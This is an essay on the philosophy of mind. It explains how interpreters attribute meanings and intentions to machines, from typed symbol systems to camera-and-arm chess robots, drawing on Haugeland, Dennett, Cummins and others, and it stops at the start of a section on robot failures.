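# How intentions are attributed to machines that see and act without words

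## What does it mean to interpret a machine as thinking about something?

People often describe machines as having thoughts and goals. They say that a chess computer "is after the rook", or that a robot vacuum cleaner "thinks the door is shut". Philosophers of mind ask when such descriptions are correct, and what could make them correct. One answer starts from symbols. If a machine takes in written marks and puts out others, an interpreter can try assigning a meaning to each mark, then check whether the outputs, read that way, are a sensible response to the inputs. This procedure works very well for typed chess moves. It is much less clear how to interpret a chess robot that has only a camera and an arm, and that neither reads nor writes. To judge that case, one needs to know how interpretation works for typed moves.

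The words "intention" and "intentionality" look alike because both go back to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, but they mean different things. An intention, in the everyday sense, is a state of aiming to do something, as when a chess player intends to castle. Intentionality is a philosopher's term for the much wider property of being about something, which *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines in one word as "aboutness". A belief about icebergs has this property, but an iceberg does not. Beliefs, hopes, fears and loves all have intentionality. Intentions have it too, but they differ from the others in their role in bringing about action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry. A player who believes that her queen is in danger and intends to move it is in two states that are about the queen, and only the second is an intention.

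Whether an interpreter's report of someone's belief is true depends on the words used, as Dennett and Haugeland point out. In their example, Jones is the Mad Strangler, so a man who sits next to Jones also sits next to the Mad Strangler. But the man may believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless. Similarly, a chess player may intend to take the undefended bishop without intending to take the bishop that is bait for a trap, even though they are the same bishop. A belief can also be about something that does not exist, such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. A chess player who believes she is under attack may spend ten minutes defending against an attack that was never there.

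### Fifteen unknown symbols

An interpretation here is a systematic assignment of meanings to all the tokens of a system. A token is a particular mark or piece, such as the pawn on e4, and a type is the kind it belongs to. Two tokens are of the same type if the same rules apply to both. In some chess sets every pawn is a different figurine, but they are all pawns because the same rules govern how they move. One can therefore sort tokens into types before knowing what any of them means.

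John Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, asks the reader to imagine a machine that prints lines made up of the ten digits and the five signs +, −, ×, ÷ and =. Read in the usual way, the lines are gibberish, but they may be in code, with each mark standing for what some other mark usually means. Haugeland tries two codes, both of which read "1" as "equals". In the first, "=" means nine, "5" means "divided by" and "÷" means eight. In the second, "=" means one, "5" means "plus" and "÷" means two. With the other marks also decoded, the six lines read as follows.

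| Printed line | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| = 6 1 = 0 4 0 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| + 1 − 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

The first code produces lines that look like equations but are all false, while the second produces six true equations. There are 15! ways to assign fifteen readings to fifteen marks, or about 1.3 trillion, and nearly all of them produce rubbish.

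It is easy to assign meanings to marks. The philosopher Frances Egan observes in *How to think about mental content* that on a simple view a state carries information as soon as some mapping gives it a content, and that we also want an account of how the assignment helps to explain anything. Haugeland counts the truth of the lines in favour of a code partly because the marks fit no reading better than any other, so a good code needs something to distinguish it from its trillion rivals, and few codes make every line true. Truth also makes a code useful for prediction. If the machine has printed 7401, nobody could guess the next mark from the shapes. On the first code the fragment reads "1 × 4 =", but that code has so far produced only falsehoods, so there is no reason to expect the mark for four. On the second it reads "9 − 6 =", and the next mark ought to be the one for three, which is "×".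 That prediction could fail, so if predictions of this kind keep succeeding, the link between the marks and the numbers is more than the interpreter's whim.

The six lines do not settle which code is right, because a third code, which Haugeland does not mention, fits them equally well. It is the second code with two readings exchanged, so that "0" means five and "+" means six. Only two of the lines contain either mark, and they now read "10 = 15 − 5" and "6 = 4 + 7 − 5", which are both true. The fragment 7401 becomes "9 − 5 =", so the next character should be "−", the mark for four, instead of "×". That character would therefore decide between two codes that fit everything the machine has printed so far equally well.

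Haugeland cares about truth mainly because to interpret something is to make sense of it, and the first code, under which the machine prints endless random falsehoods, makes no sense of it. If the machine printed the code for "8 − 4 = 5" once in a thousand lines, one could call that a mistake about eight and four, because the other lines show which marks stand for eight and four. When every line is random, nothing shows this, so there is nothing for the machine to be mistaken about, and one cannot say that it has strange opinions about arithmetic. The first code therefore fails as an interpretation, rather than being merely a worse one.

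### From truth to making sense

In the special case of arithmetic, a machine that starts from true statements and follows rules that never lead from truths to a falsehood will print only true statements, even though no part of it consults their meanings. Haugeland, borrowing a phrase of Dennett's, calls a device whose symbols stay meaningful in this automatic way a semantic engine. Outside mathematics and logic, truth is too narrow a test. Questions and commands are neither true nor false, and a true statement may still be the wrong thing to say. If a system is asked for the capital of Illinois, "Springfield" and "I don't know" both make sense as replies. "Chicago" is false but still an answer to the question, which the true statement "2 + 7 = 9" is not.

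The wider test is whether the system's outputs are consistently reasonable given its earlier inputs and other outputs. Haugeland concedes that there is no satisfactory account of what it is to make sense, and he doubts that an exact definition is possible, so he offers partial conditions. A system should draw the obvious consequences of what it accepts and tend to get rid of contradictions. If it has transducers, which convert between physical events and symbols, its reports and decisions should match what happens. In conversation it should be cooperative, roughly as the philosopher Paul Grice described, and respect the preconditions of what it says. For example, nobody can properly offer to sell Mars. A few lapses only make the system look foolish or dishonest, but if the lapses are wholesale, the interpretation is probably wrong.

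This is vague, so two interpreters may disagree about whether a reply was reasonable and have no procedure for settling it. But people who disagree about borderline replies will still agree completely about "2 + 7 = 9".

Philosophers call such conditions principles of charity. W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson developed the idea for an interpreter of an unknown language, who must work out what its speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time. If a speaker utters the same sentence whenever rain begins to fall, the interpreter would naturally translate it as "it is raining", but this assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain. Without that assumption, the sentence might mean that the sun is out, spoken by someone badly confused about the weather. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity makes the assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*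 entry divides the principle in two. Coherence requires that the attributed beliefs fit together logically, and correspondence requires that they mostly fit the world as the interpreter finds it.

Haugeland calls "charity" a misnomer, with some justification, because the principle has nothing to do with kindness. Davidson thought a belief, true or false, can be about a thing only if the believer also holds many true beliefs about that thing. This is the point about the mistaken arithmetic machine, applied to people.

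Charity, the practice of looking for the most sensible reading, does not guarantee that every machine will pass. It only helps the interpreter choose among codes, and there may be no code worth choosing. If a machine printed its fifteen marks at random, then after enough lines none of the 1.3 trillion possible codes would yield a sensible reading.

According to Haugeland, Davidson tends to judge an interpretation by whether it makes simple statements true. This test does not work for chess, because "Knight to f3" changes the position rather than describing it, so it cannot be true or false. Interpreting a chess player charitably means assuming that the moves are legal and that most of them have some point.

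### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gives an influential account of what that second assumption makes possible. He describes three strategies, or stances, that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move. The physical stance involves tracing the electrical energy through the circuits to the printed move. This would work in principle, but it is hopelessly laborious for a computer, and people mostly keep this stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't reply because it isn't plugged in. The design stance involves working through the program and predicting that the machine will do what its design prescribes, provided that no part fails. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, which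 involves working out the most rational move, given certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules of the game, and the computer's information about the position, and predicting that the computer will make it.

Dennett says it is then a small step to calling the information beliefs and the goals desires. The computer must not only store the information but have it in the way a believer does, so that it affects which move the computer chooses. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English has a lot of information on his shelves, but none of it will guide what he does.

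Predictions from the intentional stance are precarious because they fail if the program plays badly, or if the opponent predicting its moves is too weak a player to see the best one. Dennett argues that they succeed often enough to be useful when no other method is manageable. He does not claim that the computer really has beliefs. He defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and calling these "belief-analogues" instead would not change the predictions. It is a further question whether the meaning is the machine's own (original intentionality) or comes from the people who build and use it (derived intentionality).

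Haugeland's interpreter works out what a machine's marks mean, while Dennett's opponent uses the machine's goals and information to predict what it will do. The opponent's task depends on the interpreter's, because the prediction "it will take my rook" can come true only if somebody can tell that the machine's output counts as taking the rook. Dennett can skip this step because his computer prints its replies, presumably in ordinary chess notation.

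### A program that types its moves

Suppose someone comes across a program that accepts short strings from a keyboard and prints short strings in return. She types e4 and it prints e5, then she types Nf3 and it prints Nc6. The obvious scheme reads the strings as chess moves, with small letters for the columns of the board, numerals for the rows, N for a knight and no capital for a pawn. Under this scheme both replies are legal and both have a purpose, since the pawn occupies part of the centre and the knight then protects it. If N is read as a bishop instead, the program's second move is illegal, because one of Black's bishops is shut in behind its own pawns and the other is on the wrong colour of square to reach c6.

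Requiring legal chess moves is a severe test. Haugeland says an average position has thirty or thirty-five legal moves. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to write a move as a starting square followed by a different destination square (leaving pawn promotion aside), so a random string of this kind is legal less than one time in a hundred. The odds against producing ten legal replies in a row by luck are more than a hundred billion billion to one.

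A chess program that picked its moves at random from the legal ones would always play legally, but nobody would have grounds for saying that it moved the knight to protect the pawn. To justify that claim, the moves must be fitting as well as legal, and a player who assumes that the program aims at checkmate must predict its moves better than one who does not. The judgement has to cover long stretches of play because a single strange move proves little. Giving up a queen for a pawn, for example, is usually a blunder but occasionally brilliant.

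Because of the notation, the interpreter had very little to do before she could start testing. The strings arrive one at a time, each with a beginning and an end, so she never has to decide where one move stops and the next starts. Each character definitely belongs to one type, and nothing falls halfway between N and B. Haugeland illustrates the value of this with two ways of keeping track of money at poker. With plastic chips for hundreds, tens and ones, a player can bet exactly 613 units. With tablespoons of coloured sand, a measuring error of two per cent on the hundreds comes to about twelve units, so the three ones no longer matter. Chess notation is like the chips. It is also finite. Some two dozen characters combine into a few thousand strings, and anyone who has the right reading of the characters can read every string, including those the program has not yet printed.

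A program's notation cannot always determine which game it is playing. Haugeland describes a solitaire game in which pegs jump over one another on a board with thirty-three holes, and another in which the player shifts thirty-three lettered and numbered dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. The games look nothing alike, but every position and move in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Suppose a program prints "D2 D3 D4". One interpreter reads this as the peg in D2 jumping over D3 into D4, and another as three dominoes changing baskets. Both readings will keep making sense however long the program runs, whereas more output would separate rival readings of the arithmetic codes. To choose between them, one would have to find out whether the program is moving any pegs or any dominoes.

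## How can descriptions replace notation when a robot sees and moves?

Anyone in the room can see that a robot lifting pegs off a board with a mechanical arm is moving pegs and not dominoes. A camera and an arm can therefore settle a question that the printed string "D2 D3 D4" left open. *Intentionality and Cognitivism* (McClamrock, 1984) repeats Georges Rey's example of a computer that has neither and runs through identical states on two successive days. On Wednesday Jimmy Carter reads the punched cards as referring to Brezhnev, Vienna and 100-megaton bombs, and on Thursday Boris Spassky reads the same punches as referring to chess pieces and moves. If the computer's input came from a camera pointed at a chessboard, and its output moved the pieces, there would be very little reason to interpret the punches as referring to bombs.

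A robot that sees and moves gives the interpreter no writing to decode, only a scene in front of a lens and the movement of an arm. The typed chess program gave her strings, which she could sort into types before testing possible interpretations.

When a robot sees and moves instead of exchanging text, the interpreter can write the text herself. She describes what happened in front of the camera in one short sentence and what the arm did in another, then treats the first as if someone had typed it into the machine and the second as if the machine had printed it. These sentences are quasilinguistic descriptions, which the robot neither reads nor produces. The interpreter can then apply the test she used for typed moves, checking whether the outputs make sense given the earlier inputs and outputs.

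### From events to a transcript

A robot much simpler than a chess player is enough to show the steps. Imagine one that faces two upside-down cups on a table. A person puts a ball under one cup, may swap the cups a few times, and may move the ball to the other cup. Once everything has stopped moving, the robot lifts one cup with its arm.

The interpreter first divides all this into episodes. The three types of input episode are the ball going under the left cup, the ball going under the right cup, and the cups changing places. The two types of output episode are the arm lifting the left cup and the arm lifting the right one. This division takes some work because neither the scene nor the arm's movement comes in separate pieces, as keystrokes do. A moving arm is like the coloured sand at the poker table rather than the chips. If the arm tips a cup by a centimetre and then withdraws, someone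 has to decide whether it lifted the cup. The interpreter can leave out a few doubtful episodes, but her test is worthless if she leaves out those that contradict her interpretation.

Next she writes a description for each type. It should be true of the episodes in ordinary conditions and should not assume the answer to the question she is investigating. For example, she could write "The robot lifts the left cup" but not "The robot looks for the ball", which already credits the robot with a purpose and some notion of a ball.

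Finally, she replaces each episode with its description, keeping them in order, and reads the result. A typical transcript would read, "The ball goes under the left cup, the cups change places, the robot lifts the right cup," which makes sense. If in transcript after transcript the robot lifts cups regardless of where the ball went, she rejects the scheme, and with it the claim that the robot saw the ball go under the cup and meant to uncover it.

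To put the method formally, let P be a mapping that takes each type of input episode to a description, and let A be a mapping that does the same for each type of output episode. A history is a sequence of episodes e₁, e₂, …, eₙ in the order in which they happen. Its transcript, T(e₁, …, eₙ), is the sequence of descriptions that P and A give for those episodes. The condition on the scheme is then:

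for every output episode eₖ in a history, A(eₖ) makes sense given T(e₁, …, eₖ₋₁).

The condition has to hold across all the robot's histories, with the same tolerance for occasional lapses as in the typed case. The interpreter also has to check each lift against the whole history before it. If she compared it only with the latest input, she would find that after "the cups change places" the robot sometimes lifts the left cup and sometimes the right, apparently at random. To see that it was correct every time, she has to go back to where the ball started and count the changes.

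### Descriptions have to be true

The interpreter could search for P and A as she searched for the meanings of fifteen unknown marks. She has three input descriptions to assign to three types of episode, and two output descriptions to assign to two types, which gives 3! × 2! = 12 possible schemes. Suppose the robot always finds the ball. Eight of the schemes describe the exchange of the cups as the ball going under a particular cup. If one of them were right, the robot should always lift that cup directly after an exchange, but it lifts the left cup after some exchanges and the right cup after others, so all eight fail. Under two more, the robot always lifts the empty cup, which would make sense only if it were trying to avoid the ball.

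That leaves the obvious scheme and its mirror image, which swaps "left" and "right". The mirror-image transcripts are entirely consistent, since the robot lifts the right cup whenever the ball goes under it, and the exchanges work out too. If these were lines of code from an unknown machine, an interpreter would have no reason to prefer either scheme. But an interpreter who can see the table will immediately reject the mirror-image scheme, because it puts the ball on the right when it was on the left.

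In the typed case, the fifteen marks had no meaning until someone found a code, and the interpreter chose the code that made the machine seem sensible. The words she uses to describe the robot, such as "left", "cup" and "ball", already have meanings, so she cannot adjust them to make it seem sensible. She has to ask whether the robot's behaviour, truly described, is what one would expect of something that had perceived those events and wanted the ball. She still has some freedom, because many different descriptions are true of any one episode.

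The qualification "in ordinary conditions" is needed because the robot may be tricked. Suppose the person pretends to put the ball under the left cup but keeps it in his hand, and the camera receives the same images as it would if he had really put it there. The right description of the input is still "the ball goes under the left cup", even though it is false. When the robot lifts the left cup and finds nothing, its action still makes sense, as a human spectator's would. The test is whether the output is reasonable given the information the robot had, so P has to be based on what reaches the camera, and a robot can pass without finding the ball.

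### Why the scheme must be systematic and fixed in advance

Haugeland mentions an old complaint against explaining behaviour by thoughts, which is that one can always trump up a million ideas and motives to account for whatever an organism does. The complaint would be fair if the interpreter could choose her descriptions as she went along, because no behaviour would then count against her. For example, a robot might lift one of the two cups at random. If it lifted the left cup when the ball was on the right, she could say that this time the ball looked to the robot as if it were going under the left one. If it lifted the right cup next time, she could say that it saw correctly.

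A scheme fixed in advance can fail. The random robot has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lifting the correct cup ten times in a row, so ten successes under a fixed scheme are fairly good evidence that the robot is not choosing at random. Ten successes under descriptions that the interpreter invented afterwards are no evidence, because she was bound to get them. She may use early trials to find a workable scheme, as people do with codes, but she then has to test it on new ones.

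A systematic interpreter uses the same description every time the same type of episode occurs, and her descriptions follow general patterns that also cover types that haven't occurred yet. Suppose there are ten cups in a row instead of two. The ball can go under any of them, and any of 45 pairs can change places, which makes 55 types of input episode. The interpreter would do better to use two patterns, "the ball goes under cup m" and "cups m and n change places", than to write 55 unrelated sentences. The patterns commit her to a description of an exchange between cups three and eight before anyone has made one. Chess notation has the same advantage. Without general patterns, the scheme would be a list of what has happened so far, and the interpreter could add each new entry to suit herself.

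### A mapping between two functions

The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, gives a more exact account of how an interpretation connects a physical process with something that it is not. His main example is an adding machine. Addition relates numbers, and numbers are not states of any machine, so it is a little puzzling that a machine can add. What the machine literally does is respond to a sequence of button presses (clear, first number, plus, second number, equals) with a display. Call the function from button presses to displays g. On Cummins's account, the machine adds if there is an interpretation I, assigning numbers to presses and displays, such that

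g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

A person who presses the buttons and reads off the number that the display stands for will get the same answer as someone who works out which numbers the presses stand for and adds them. Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the London bridge with two spans, one above the other. The lower span is g, which leads from presses to display. The upper span is addition, which leads from a pair of numbers to their sum. The interpretation provides the towers that join the spans at each end.

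The picture suits the robot with the cups quite well. Its lower span leads from a history of episodes to a movement of the arm, and its upper span leads from a transcript to the sensible thing to do. P and A belong to the towers. The picture has to change for a robot that plays chess, because a chess position may offer several sensible moves, whereas two numbers have only one sum. Let g(h) be the episode that the robot produces after history h, and let S(T(h)) be the set of outputs that would make sense after the transcript of h. The condition is then that A(g(h)) is a member of S(T(h)). When the set always has one member, as it does with the cups, this becomes an equation like Cummins's. When the set is large, meeting the condition means less, because a robot that moved at random would look sensible half the time if half of its possible outputs made sense.

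Cummins makes clear that the interpretation has to fit what the machine does, whatever anyone intended. If someone mislabeled the buttons of an adding machine and crossed the wires of its display, the marks would still mean to us what they always mean. But to find out what they meant in the machine, we would have to look for an interpretation under which it adds. Similarly, a programmer may say that a data structure in a bridge-playing program represents the opponent's hand. If the program doesn't work, Cummins thinks she should strictly say that she meant it to represent the hand.

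Cummins's account is a theory of representation in computational explanations of the mind, and he denies that this kind of representation is the same as intentionality. He compares it to the way a graph represents a set of data. It is also relative to a target. A mathematical model may fit one system better than another, but Cummins thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which of them the model "really" represents. By that standard, the mirror-image scheme for the cups is as good as the obvious one, since the arm's movements fit both equally well. The method for robots therefore also requires the descriptions to be true of the episodes, a condition that Cummins's equation does not include.

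### Symbols inside the robot

So far the sentences have existed only in the interpreter's notes, but many philosophers and psychologists have made a bolder claim about intelligent systems. Haugeland (1978), in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, describes cognitivism as roughly the position that intelligent behaviour can only be explained by internal cognitive processes, meaning rational thought in a very broad sense. A scientist who takes this approach interprets the internal states and processes themselves as meaningful. According to Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, cognitivists think cognition takes propositions as input and produces other propositions that are rationally related to them. He adds that this is why some cognitivists do not count early perception as part of cognition. A camera image is not a proposition, so something has to turn it into one before any reasoning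 can start.

In Haugeland's *Semantic engines*, transducers connect a machine's symbols to its surroundings. An input transducer responds to the surroundings by adding a token to the symbols already in the machine, and an output transducer responds to certain tokens by producing physical behaviour. For the robot with the cups, the camera and its circuits might add a token, K7, whenever the ball goes under the left cup. The program might then step from K7 to another token, M2, which might make the arm lift that cup. The interpreter assigns meanings to the tokens rather than to the episodes, reading K7 as a report that the ball has gone under the left cup and M2 as a decision to lift it.

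Haugeland sets one condition for input and one for output. When a transducer adds a token that the interpreter reads as a report, the report ought to be correct, other things being equal. When a transducer responds to a token that she reads as a decision, the behaviour ought to be the action decided on, again other things being equal. If a token regularly appears when a rabbit runs by, and an interpreter reads it as reporting a flaming giraffe, the system makes little sense on that reading, and the reading is probably defective.

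Haugeland says that the condition on reports is essentially Quine's requirement that a translation preserve stimulus meaning. In Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), the stimulus meaning of a sentence is roughly the range of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and the range that would prompt dissent. If people assent to an unknown sentence when a rabbit runs past and dissent when there is no rabbit, a linguist should look for an English sentence that English speakers would accept and reject in the same circumstances. By stimulation, Quine meant what happens at the surface of the body, such as the pattern of light that strikes the eye. The person who hides the ball in his hand therefore produces the same stimulation as an honest person would, and K7 keeps its stimulus meaning even though the report is false. Quine does not mention the corresponding condition on output, as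 Haugeland points out, but it seems just as necessary. If M2 reliably made the arm lift the right cup, there would be little reason to read it as a decision to lift the left one.

An interpretation of the inner tokens also gives the mappings P and A. Let M(t) be the meaning of token t. If episodes of type i make the camera's transducer add the token t, then P(i) is M(t). If the token d makes the arm perform an episode of type o, then A(o) is M(d), apart from the grammatical difference between "lift the left cup" and "the robot lifts the left cup". So anyone who can interpret the symbols inside a robot with working transducers can also write the transcript. But being able to write a sensible transcript for a robot does not imply that there are symbols inside it.

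### What each version claims, and what would refute it

An interpreter who relies on descriptions alone claims that the robot's movements are related to what happens in front of it as they would be if the robot took in certain facts and acted reasonably on them. She does not say how the robot produces these movements. Cummins points out that a set mousetrap satisfies a function from trippings to snappings without computing anything. Likewise, the interpreter only needs the robot to satisfy the right function.

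John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes almost the same division in *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1978), a reply to Haugeland's doubts about cognitivism. He distinguishes "competence cognitivism", which relates the output of a mental process to its inputs as a conclusion to its premises, from "performance cognitivism", which regards the actual mechanism as a process of deduction. Evidence that the brain gets certain results too fast to have deduced them would be a legitimate challenge to performance cognitivism, but not to competence cognitivism. One can therefore relate a skilled action to its input as a conclusion to its premises without supposing that any deduction produced it. McCarthy accepted performance cognitivism for some mental phenomena and competence cognitivism for many more. Competence cognitivism is still narrower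 than the method for robots, since a chess move can make sense without following from anything by deduction.

To refute the claim about inner symbols, an engineer has to look inside the robot. She might find no token that regularly appears when the ball goes under the left cup, or she might find such tokens but discover that the arm works the same way after she disconnects them. She will find some internal difference between a robot that has seen the ball go left and one that has seen it go right, because otherwise the arm would do the same thing in both cases. But that difference need not be a symbol. On Haugeland's account, a symbol is a token of a definite type that the machine handles according to rules, and a voltage that rises and falls with the ball's position may not meet that definition.

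None of these discoveries would count against an interpreter who had claimed only that her descriptions fit. Her claim fails if the robot's behaviour stops making sense under the scheme she has fixed. It also fails if the behaviour fits the scheme but doesn't depend on what is in front of the camera. Suppose the ball is iron and the arm carries a magnet that pulls the arm towards the correct cup. The transcripts will be perfect, but if she covers the lens, the arm will still find the ball. The events in front of the camera were therefore never inputs to the arm, and she was wrong to say that the robot acted on what it saw. She doesn't need a theory of what is inside the robot, but she does need to know that the episodes described by P affect the episodes described by A.

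The bolder claim is riskier, but it may help an engineer locate a fault. When a robot lifts the wrong cup, the transcript shows only that the action did not make sense. An engineer who can read the tokens may be able to tell whether the camera's circuits added the wrong report, the program made a foolish decision from a correct report, or the arm failed to carry out a sensible decision. In a person, these would be a mistake of perception, a mistake of reasoning and a slip of the hand, and an interpreter would want to know which had occurred. The fault may be hard to find even with the machine open. Cummins notes that when a program performs badly, it is often difficult to tell whether the trouble is in its data structures or in the processes that operate on them.

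Some philosophers think the more modest claim is too weak. McClamrock distinguishes two systems that compute the same function from two that compute it in the same way, passing representations between the same kinds of processor. He calls the first kind of similarity essentially behaviouristic, and grants that one system may have a mind while another with the same relations between input and output does not. If he is right, a perfect transcript does not establish that a robot has a mind, although it may still accurately describe how the robot's actions fit its surroundings.

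Dietrich's objection concerns the function itself. He imagines two devices that give the product of any two numbers within a certain range. Asked for 4 × 7, one adds four sevens, while the other looks up the answer in a prepared table. In his view, only the first is a multiplier. He would call both multipliers only in an extraordinary case, for example if they took the same time and gave off the same heat, and nobody could open them. He also observes that any finite stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many functions. He thinks our justification for choosing one is an understandable procedure by which the system computes it.

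The same contrast is possible with the cups. One robot might have a two-way switch, which the camera's circuits set when the ball goes under a cup and flip each time the cups change places. Another might have a table that lists the correct cup for every sequence of up to twenty input episodes. The table would be very large, since there are about 3.5 billion sequences of exactly twenty (3²⁰). An interpreter who never watched more than twenty episodes in a sequence would write equally good transcripts for both robots. Someone who had seen both mechanisms would have reason to expect the first robot to keep finding the ball indefinitely and the second to fail at the twenty-first episode. An interpreter who looks only at behaviour has no such reason, but she can make the cups change places once more and see which one the arm lifts.

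## What does the method say about a chess robot, move by move?

In this example, a robot plays White using a camera above the chessboard and an arm that can reach every square. It has no keyboard, screen or voice. Each side opens by moving the pawn in front of its king two squares (written 1.e4 e5). The arm then closes its gripper on the knight at g1, carries it to f3, lets go and returns to rest.

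The interpreter starts with what the robot had to respond to. Physically, a hand slid a black pawn two squares and the camera's image changed. She describes this as "Black's pawn goes from e7 to e5" and the arm's movement as "White's knight goes from g1 to f3". The reason linking the two moves is that the pawn on e5 has no defender and a knight on f3 attacks it.

This is weak evidence on its own. A robot with its lens covered could play pawn to e4, knight to f3 and bishop to c4 by rote, since hardly anything Black does so early makes those moves illegal. To find out more, the interpreter can play Black and blunder by putting her queen on g5, where the knight can take it. The transcript then continues as follows.

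| Physical event | Description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hand slides a black pawn two squares | Black's pawn goes from e7 to e5 | (input) |
| The arm carries a knight to a new square | White's knight goes from g1 to f3 | It attacks an undefended pawn |
| A hand slides the black queen along a diagonal | Black's queen goes from d8 to g5 | (input) |
| The arm lifts the queen off the board, then carries the knight to the empty square | White's knight takes the queen on g5 | It wins Black's strongest piece, and nothing can take the knight in return |

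A robot playing by rote would have moved its bishop to c4, leaving the opposing queen free to take a pawn. This robot took the queen instead, which is some evidence that it registered where the queen went.

The arm made two trips to complete the capture, but they count as one move. A third trip to straighten the knight on its square would not have counted as a move. The interpreter uses the rules of chess to divide the arm's activity into episodes, so she needs some reason to think the robot is playing chess.

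### Legal moves and good moves

After 1.e4 e5, White has 29 legal moves: fourteen with pawns, five with knights, five with the bishop on f1, four with the queen and one with the king. As in the typed case, there are 4,032 pairs of squares to choose from, so an arm that carried pieces between squares at random would move legally about 0.7% of the time. If the odds stayed similar throughout the game, the probability of ten legal moves in a row would be

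(29 / 4,032)¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²².

This opponent is arguably too weak, because it mostly reaches for empty squares or Black's pieces. A stronger one always picks up a white piece and puts it on another square. It has 16 × 63 = 1,008 options, so it moves legally about 2.9% of the time. Its chance of making ten legal moves in a row is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is a million times higher than the weaker opponent's but still negligible.

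Ten legal moves therefore give the interpreter excellent grounds for writing "White plays knight to f3" instead of "the arm carries the knight to f3". As with the typed program, they do not show that the robot wants to win. To conclude that, she needs evidence that the moves are good. When the black queen arrived on g5, White had 27 legal moves, and only one captured the queen. If the robot gets five such chances over several games and takes the queen each time, a player choosing legal moves at random would match it about once in 14 million attempts.

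In most positions, it may be harder to establish whether a move is good. Haugeland assumes an average of about 32 options per turn, which gives about a thousand combinations for each pair of moves and 10¹²⁰ for a game of forty such pairs, so nobody can check a move by playing out everything that might follow. The interpreter has to consult a much stronger player or program, or keep to positions in which the best move is obvious. She also has to watch for other aims that would lead to the same moves. For example, a robot whose only aim was to capture pieces would also have taken the queen.

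Around 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built El Ajedrecista ("the chess player"), a machine that always won the one ending it played, in which White has a king and rook and Black has only a king. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The Chess Player*, Torres Quevedo wanted a machine that could observe the moves its opponent freely chose and respond appropriately, which is very nearly the test of making sense. IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo* describes how the machine detected the pieces electrically and moved its own with what amounted to a mechanical arm. It had no image to interpret, only electrical contacts, which, like keystrokes, are either made or not.

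El Ajedrecista eventually checkmated the black king however it moved, but the machine followed a short list of fixed rules that did not always produce the quickest mate. Hackaday's *The Chess Computer from 1912* (2023) reports that mate could take up to 63 moves, although under the standard rules the game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A player trying to win would hurry as the fiftieth move approached, but the machine did not. "It is trying to give checkmate" therefore fits its behaviour better than "it is trying to win the game".

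Even the better description is not much use for prediction. An opponent who took Dennett's intentional stance would expect the most rational move, the one leading to the fastest mate, and would often be wrong. Someone who knew the rules inside the machine would be right every time. Haugeland mentions this ending as one of the few parts of chess with an algorithm, a procedure guaranteed to give the result. In most other positions no such procedure is practical, and both people and machines rely on rules of thumb.

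### Robots with cameras

*Gambit* (Matuszek, Mayton and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot much closer to the imagined one. The robot, also called Gambit, plays with ordinary chess sets on ordinary boards, using an arm with a two-jawed gripper and a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view. Its software keeps only the points above the surface of the board, groups them into clusters and assigns each cluster to one of the 64 squares. It then sorts the clusters into black and white, using colours recorded at the start of the game. Fifteen times a second, this produces a list of the occupied squares and the colour of the piece on each.

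The list does not include the type of each piece, so Gambit has to start from a known position and keep track from there. When the list changes, the chess program GNU Chess checks whether the change is valid. If it isn't, Gambit asks the opponent to correct it.

The engineers have in effect built a mapping like the interpreter's P, from scenes in front of the camera to descriptions in chess terms. Someone who studies Gambit can compare her own descriptions with the machine's records, which use the usual letter for each piece. Gambit also announces every move aloud in everyday language. It is a robot without words only if someone turns its voice off, and even then it still uses a notation internally.

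Matuszek and colleagues contrast their robot with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton that its owner first exhibited in 1770. A chess master hidden inside followed the game using magnets in the pieces and worked the arm. An interpreter watching it play would have obtained excellent transcripts. She would have correctly concluded that somebody had taken in the moves and meant the replies, and her only mistake would have been to think it was the machine rather than the hidden player.

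More recently, Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a cheap 3D-printed arm to move a king from one square to another on an otherwise empty board. They controlled the arm with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A typical instruction is "Move the king from e4 to a5". The robot does not choose its moves in these trials. Someone gives the robot its goal in words, so the interpreter does not need to work it out. Kripner and Straka also built a system that plays full games with the same arm, but they present it only as a demonstration and did not evaluate it.

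Their trials are still useful here because the researchers had to decide what counts as moving a king to a5, which nobody has to decide in typed chess. A trial succeeds if the robot has released the king and it ends up standing with its centre inside the square. They also recorded whether a trial met a stricter standard, with the whole base inside. Their squares are 31 mm wide and the king's base is 20 mm across, so under the stricter standard the centre has to land in a patch 11 mm wide, about an eighth of the square's area.

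### Four failures

A chess robot can go wrong in several ways that look similar from the outside. The interpreter can often tell them apart without inspecting the robot's internals if she watches what it does next.

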